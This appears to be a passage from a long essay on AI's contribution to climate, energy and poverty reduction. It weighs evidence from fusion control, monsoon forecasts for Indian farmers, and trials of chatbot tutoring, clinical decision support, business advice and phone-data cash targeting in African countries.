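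AI is good at controlling the plasma in fusion experiments. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a system in a simulator, then used it to control the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. It held the plasma in several shapes and also maintained two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a team led from Princeton used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine in time to avoid it. DeepMind has since begun working with the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems on how to run the company's next machine.

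Control is only one of the problems with fusion. In December 2022, an American laser experiment produced about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, more than the 2 megajoules its lasers delivered, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. By the end of 2025, no tokamak had produced more fusion energy than was delivered to heat its fuel. At that time, Commonwealth expected its test machine to do so in 2027 and hoped to open a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s. ITER, the large international tokamak in France, is not due to use full fusion fuel until 2039.

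Engineers also need walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment, and a way to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that most designs burn. A station producing a gigawatt of electricity would use more than 100 kilograms of tritium a year, and the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms. The station would therefore have to breed its own from lithium, and nobody has tested the full equipment for that. AI can simulate materials and suggest designs, but engineers still have to expose steel samples to neutrons over long periods to learn how they age.

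So fusion clearly fails the third of the five conditions, quick tests and construction. Money is less of a problem than it was. The German start-up Proxima Fusion has raised roughly $200 million, Kahn reports, and technology companies want the power. Even if Commonwealth's planned station opened on time, its 400 megawatts would supply only about 0.01 per cent of the world's electricity. Fusion could matter in the second half of the century, but expecting it sooner means assuming that people will build and test large machines much faster than they ever have.

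### Hurricanes and the monsoon

Weather forecasts help people live with the weather, including the more extreme weather that climate change brings, though they do not cut emissions. AI has improved forecasts faster than it has improved anything else in this field. Forecasting suits AI well because weather services have decades of free records to train a model on, and every forecast can be checked within days.

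Google DeepMind's hurricane model is the best example. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and did about as well on their strength. Part of one season is a small sample, but the result agrees with the longer record.

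An extra day of warning helps only if people act on it. A city needs time to evacuate, and some residents stay whatever the forecast. Nobody has yet measured how many lives or how much property the better forecasts have saved.

Many farmers in India depend on one four-month rainy season and have to decide when to sow. If they sow before the steady rain arrives, or if a dry spell follows, the seeds can die. A month's warning would help, but forecasters have tried to provide one for at least 150 years without much success, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). The study tested how well six AI weather models predict the date when continuous rain starts in each place, because a model can predict air pressure well and still be useless for planting.

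The winning forecast blended NeuralGCM, a Google model, with a model from the European weather centre and historical data, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative at the University of Chicago. In tests against 60 years of Indian rain-gauge records, this kind of blend beat forecasts based on past averages up to 30 days ahead. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts to about 38 million farmers by text message and WhatsApp. The monsoon reached southern India early that year, then stalled for about 20 days. The AI forecast predicted the stall three weeks ahead, and farmers had no other warning of it, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025).

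The programme cost roughly $1 million, or about 2.7 US cents a farmer. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring theory, thinks it probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar spent, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Kremer co-directs the initiative that helped to build the forecast, so his estimate needs checking. A return of $100 per dollar would mean an average gain of $2.70 for each farmer who got a message. About a quarter of the farmers surveyed said they had changed their plans, according to Human Progress' *AI could dramatically improve weather forecasting*. If only those farmers benefited, they would each have to gain about $11 on average to produce that return.

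That is plausible. The Innovation Commission lists four randomised trials of weather forecasts in which farmers gained between $5 and $141 each. In a fifth trial, in the Indian state of Telangana, families who got a forecast of the monsoon's arrival ate 7% more food. But those trials tested other forecasts, and people may overstate in a survey how much a message influenced them. Farmers in another Indian trial did not respond, perhaps because they were getting up to a hundred messages a month. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant scientist Arun Shanker warns that a wrong forecast would also cost farmers money, since they would lose seedlings and have to sow again.

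Even so, the monsoon forecast comes closer to meeting all five conditions than anything else in climate or energy. AI could already do the work, and farmers lacked a forecast that far ahead. Old rainfall records let researchers test it in advance, and the government paid for the messages and sent them. Only the farmers' response is still partly unmeasured, and India could measure it cheaply. The government has phone numbers for more than 100 million farmers and reached 38 million in 2025, so it could choose at random which districts to add next and compare their harvests with those in districts still waiting.

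## Poverty and poor countries

India's monsoon forecasts reached 38 million farmers for a few cents each because the farmers had phones and the government had their numbers. Most of what poor countries lack is harder to deliver. Many people still go without power lines, clean water and trained nurses, though none of these is new.

Oral rehydration salts are a mix of sugar and salts that a carer dissolves in clean water. The drink can keep a child with diarrhoea alive. Doctors have known this since about 1970, and a packet costs pennies, yet the World Health Organization estimates that diarrhoea still kills roughly 440,000 children under five every year.

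### Why technology arrives late and spreads thinly

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn traced 15 technologies through 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). The average country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they attribute at least a quarter of the income differences between countries to differences in adoption. The delays have shortened over time. But Comin and Martí Mestieri found in 2018 that poor countries use a technology less intensively than rich countries do once they have it, and that this gap has widened. A chatbot can reach every connected country on the day of its release, so for AI the gap in use matters more than the delay.

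Poor countries also have little capital. A tailor without reliable power has no use for an electric sewing machine, and about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Weak institutions make the shortage worse, because few people will lend to or invest in a firm if the courts don't enforce contracts or officials can seize its profits.

Firms do not use some methods even though they would cost little. In an experiment in India, Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and others gave textile factories free management consulting. The consultants taught routines that were standard elsewhere, such as recording defects and tracking stock, and productivity rose 17% in the first year. Many owners had not heard of the routines or had not believed they would be profitable.

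Poor countries sometimes need an invention that does not yet exist. High-yielding wheat and rice spread through Asia from the 1960s, after plant breeders developed varieties that suited local conditions. In *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), Gollin, Hansen and Wingender estimate that delaying this Green Revolution by ten years would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. A better malaria vaccine or crops that survive more heat could be similar cases today. But these are exceptions, and faster research alone would leave most causes of poverty in place.

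### How countries caught up

Countries that escaped poverty quickly did so mainly by copying. South Korea built its first large modern steel mill with Japanese money and technology and opened it in 1973. Two years later Hyundai launched the first car it had developed itself, which had a Mitsubishi engine. In South Korea, Taiwan and later China, workers moved from farms to factories that sold their goods abroad, and families and firms saved a large share of their income, which paid for more machines.

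Poorer countries can grow much faster than the leading economies by copying their technology, but few have sustained very fast growth. In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, a panel led by the economist Michael Spence, counted only 13 economies that had grown by an average of 7% a year or more for at least 25 years since 1950.

Amodei hopes for economic growth of 20% a year. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the population grows about 2.5% a year, that would mean about 17% per person. The table shows how long income would take to grow sixfold at different rates. A sixfold increase would bring the region roughly to China's present level.

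| Growth in income per person | Precedent | Years to multiply income by six |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | United States since 1870 | about 90 |
| 5% a year | India since the early 1990s | about 37 |
| 7% a year | South Korea, 1960 to 1990 | about 26 |
| 9% a year | China, 1980 to 2010 | about 21 |
| 17% a year | None, apart from oil booms | about 11 |

Guyana's economy grew about 40% a year between 2020 and 2024, after foreign companies began pumping oil offshore. A country without such a resource can't copy that.

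Investment is one reason for the limit. If a country's machines, buildings and roads are worth two to three years of its output, growing 10% a year at that ratio means adding capital worth 20% to 30% of output every year and spending another 10% to 15% to replace what wears out. China invested a little over 45% of its output at its peak, so 10% growth is about as much as a country with an exceptionally high savings rate can pay for. Growth of 20% would take 50% to 75% of output. A country could reach that rate with less of its own output only if foreigners paid for much of the investment or if AI helped it get far more out of each machine and road.

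The World Bank is nearly as hopeful as Amodei, but with conditions. Its press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says these economies could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Fitting a century of ordinary growth into ten years would require growth of about 22% a year. The bank's full report, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), is more restrained. It says AI will raise productivity much less in developing economies than in rich ones if their use of AI and their mix of jobs stay as they are. Catching up in a decade therefore depends on closing gaps that governments have been trying to close for generations.

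The World Bank makes a more modest argument, that even without new inventions AI can help poor countries by cheaply supplying some of the skills they lack. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Researchers have tested this argument in schools, clinics and small firms.

### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

Private tutoring works well but costs too much for most schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of a cheaper kind in nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, pupils aged about 15 stayed after school twice a week for 90 minutes of English practice with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Two pupils shared each computer. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them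 on task but did not teach. A lottery gave places to 657 of the 1,328 pupils who applied.

Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The winners' scores also rose by 0.21 standard deviations on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The trial's headline figure of 0.31 comes from a test that also covered AI and digital skills.

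The pilot cost about $48 a pupil, and adding one more pupil would cost about $9. De Simone and colleagues equate the gain to between one and a half and two years of normal schooling. This implies that a normal year in these schools adds only about 0.16 standard deviations, so the gain is smaller than it sounds.

The trial has weaknesses. Only 64% of the pupils who won places in the lottery and 50% of those who lost took the final test. The gain stays positive under a method that allows for the worst effects of this difference. But one large school accounts for about a third of the pupils, and without it the gain on the full test falls from 0.31 to 0.16, which could plausibly be chance. The pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may come from the winners' 18 additional hours of English.

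A trial in Sierra Leone avoided that last problem by using AI in place of some ordinary lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes over eight weeks in late 2025. Google randomly chose half of the classes to spend two of their four weekly lessons working in pairs with its Gemini chatbot while a teacher led the activity. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes' scores, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the exams.

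Stronger pupils gained more in both countries. Google estimates that pupils who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while those who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. Google suspects that motivation, reading and computer skills held the weaker pupils back. The pupils who most need an AI tutor may therefore need a person to help them use it.

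Gains may also shrink in longer programmes. *One Click Away*, a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, found that Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the charity Khan Academy, raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. American schools start from a higher level, but the trial lasted more than ten times as long as the Nigerian one.

### A cheap method that already works

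Many pupils in poor countries fall behind the syllabus in their first years at school and never catch up, so grouping them by what they can already do helps a lot. Schools in India, Kenya, Ghana and Zambia have raised scores this way, sometimes with volunteers instead of teachers. Software can also adjust lessons to each pupil's level. In an Indian trial that De Simone and colleagues cite, pupils who used an older adaptive program after school gained 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months.

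The tutoring trial compares well with these methods, but not decisively. A 2023 review of 150 education programmes found that teaching pupils at their own level with the help of technology returned an average of $65 for every dollar spent. De Simone and colleagues estimate $161 to $260 for their six-week pilot and $62 to $100 for a year-long version in which pupils learned no more than in the pilot. Their estimates assume that six weeks of tutoring raises a pupil's wages by 14% throughout their working life, but nobody has followed the pupils long enough to check this.

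On this evidence, a chatbot is about as good as the best methods schools already have. It might be easier to spread, because regrouping pupils takes a lot of adult time and the region is short of teachers. But schools without computers could start regrouping immediately.

### A second opinion in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but no medical degree. As the officer types notes, GPT-4o checks them in the background. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell means advice is available, and a red alert stays on the screen until the officer has read it.

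*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 of the clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Doctors who read a sample of the notes, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients fared about the same in both groups. When the clinics phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they did not feel better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

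*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an independently led follow-up, looked mainly at how patients fared. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the results favoured the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

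The notes improved again, and the researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. The model cost about 4 cents a patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The trial rules out a large short-term benefit but not a small, cheap one. When treatment fails for only 2% of patients, even a good tool can't improve results much, and Agweyu and colleagues say a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital stays.

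A 14-day average can also miss rare but important cases. A Penda clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

A trial in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests why health workers' notes can improve when care does not (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*). The workers, who had less training than a doctor, examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, and could then revise it after reading comments from an AI model. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patients, so the workers' plans were not used in anyone's treatment.

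The workers liked the AI advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The advice removed some needless malaria tests but added needless ones for urinary infections and anaemia. It was about as likely to move a worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them.

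An AI that reads only the notes has no information about what a health worker failed to ask or see. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, though not by much. Their result is a good reason to discount the 16% fall in errors in the first Kenyan study, which also relied on written notes.

Simpler tools have worked too. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added computer reminders, without AI, that guided staff through treating common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that these reminders and other efforts to improve care raised the share of staff decisions that followed national guidelines from 40% to more than 90% within a year. The reminders covered few conditions, while an AI can comment on any condition. But before Penda introduced the AI, the reminders had probably prevented many of the mistakes that were easiest to fix. Clinics without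 such reminders might gain more from either tool.

### Business advice in Kenya

Poor countries need good management, but a café or a car wash can't afford consultants. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial of a cheap substitute, an adviser built on GPT-4. The trial ran from May to November 2023 with 640 Kenyan small-business owners, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Half of the owners could ask the adviser questions over WhatsApp, the messaging app that most Kenyans already use.

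*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that an AI adviser had no clear effect on business owners' average revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start did just over 15% better with the adviser, and those who were struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

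The split comes from dividing the sample after finding no average effect, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But it fits the tutoring results, in which stronger pupils also gained most. It also helps explain why the Indian factories improved so much, since their consultants stayed for months and helped put the changes into practice. Newer models give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023, and they may learn to refuse or simplify a plan that an owner can't afford, though nobody has shown this in a trial.

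### Choosing who gets cash in Togo

More than half of Togo's people lived below the international poverty line when COVID-19 arrived, according to J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer*. The government wanted to send them money quickly but had no register of who was poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the system the government used instead.

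Software first picked out the poorest districts from satellite images. The researchers then surveyed thousands of people by phone about their spending and trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. The model estimated how poor the other phone users in those districts were, and the government sent the poorest roughly $15 a month for five months through their phones. More than 100,000 people received money.

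Aiken and colleagues compared whom each method would have missed, but did not run a randomised trial. Choosing people by phone data left out 4% to 21% fewer of the poor than choosing by area, which was the government's alternative. But they calculate that it left out 9% to 35% more than a full register would have. If a register had missed 30 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would have missed between 33 and 41. A register takes years to build, so the phone method makes most sense in an emergency.

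A later randomised trial by the same team found that the payments improved food security and mental health. The model could not detect these improvements in the phone data, so it was better at ranking people than at tracking changes in their lives.

The method has been hard to apply in new places. After an attempt in Bangladesh fell short, the World Bank concluded that phone data are "not yet a solution" for finding poor people. The poorest are also the least likely to own a phone, and people who learn how the model scores them might change how they use their phones.

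### Call centres

AI could also close off a way out of poverty, because robots and chatbots threaten the repetitive jobs that helped poor countries begin to develop. The Korea Times reports that more than 17 million call-centre workers are among those at risk.

Large American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home while AI was changing customer service, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. But in the Philippines, call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also reports that overseas employment is still rising. Economists who study the industry attribute this to a form of the rebound effect, in which AI makes each call cheaper to handle, so companies offer more service and send more of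 the work abroad.

That growth may not last. The Philippine figures stop in 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. Simple calls are also the easiest for AI to take over, so the entry-level work may be gone when the next country tries this route.

For now, generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries, and could make another 16.2% of jobs in developing countries much more productive, according to MyJoyOnline's account of the World Bank's report. Farmers and market traders face little risk, but also stand to gain less, because they do little of their work on a computer.

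Call centres could never have employed everyone, since Africa needs 21 million new jobs every year, more than call centres employ worldwide, according to the Korea Times. But if AI replaced call-centre work, countries would lose one of the few ways to sell services abroad without building factories first. Jobs in construction, tourism and care would still grow with local incomes, but they don't bring in the same export earnings.

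### Electricity, connections and language

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that poor countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). He is right that using AI costs far less than building it, but users still need power, a device and a connection. Fewer than four in ten Africans use the internet, and the World Bank notes that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone.

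Most of the trials took place at sites that already had computers. The Nigerian schools took part because they had computer laboratories, but pupils still lost time to power cuts and dropped connections. Penda's clinics have kept electronic records since 2017. A rural clinic that keeps its notes on paper would first have to buy computers and get staff to type during visits, which would cost far more than 4 cents a patient.

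Language also limits who can benefit from AI. A few languages dominate the text that companies use to train AI models, and many African languages have little written material online. The Nigerian pupils were studying English, the language the chatbot handles best. A health worker who speaks with patients in Hausa and writes notes in English has to translate before the AI can help, and may lose details in doing so. Voice systems would help people who read poorly, but only if they recognize the speaker's accent and dialect.

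### Tutors, health advice and 20% growth

The five conditions separate the uses that researchers have tried from the growth that optimists hope for.

| Condition | Tutoring in schools | Advice for health workers | Growth of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can already do the work | Yes, with a teacher present | Partly, since patients have not clearly fared better | No |
| A missing invention is the obstacle | Partly, because human tutors cost too much | Seldom | Seldom |
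| Tests and construction can be quick | Yes, where schools have computers and power | Yes, where clinics keep electronic records | No |
| Someone will pay | Probably, at about $9 for each extra pupil | Yes, if a few cents is the whole cost | Unknown |
| Governments and users act | Yes in trials, unknown across a country | Partly, since staff often ignore the advice | Varies widely |

Tutoring comes closest to meeting all five. A government could remove much of the remaining doubt by running a trial that lasts a full school year, includes rural schools and gives one group of pupils the same extra hours with a teacher and no AI. It could also use the trial to test whether weaker pupils catch up when an adult helps them with the chatbot.

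For growth, most countries don't meet the second condition, so better AI would not be enough. A government that used AI to plan a power line would still have to buy the land, borrow the money and collect the bills. If it did all that, its economy could probably grow at East Asian rates with existing technology.
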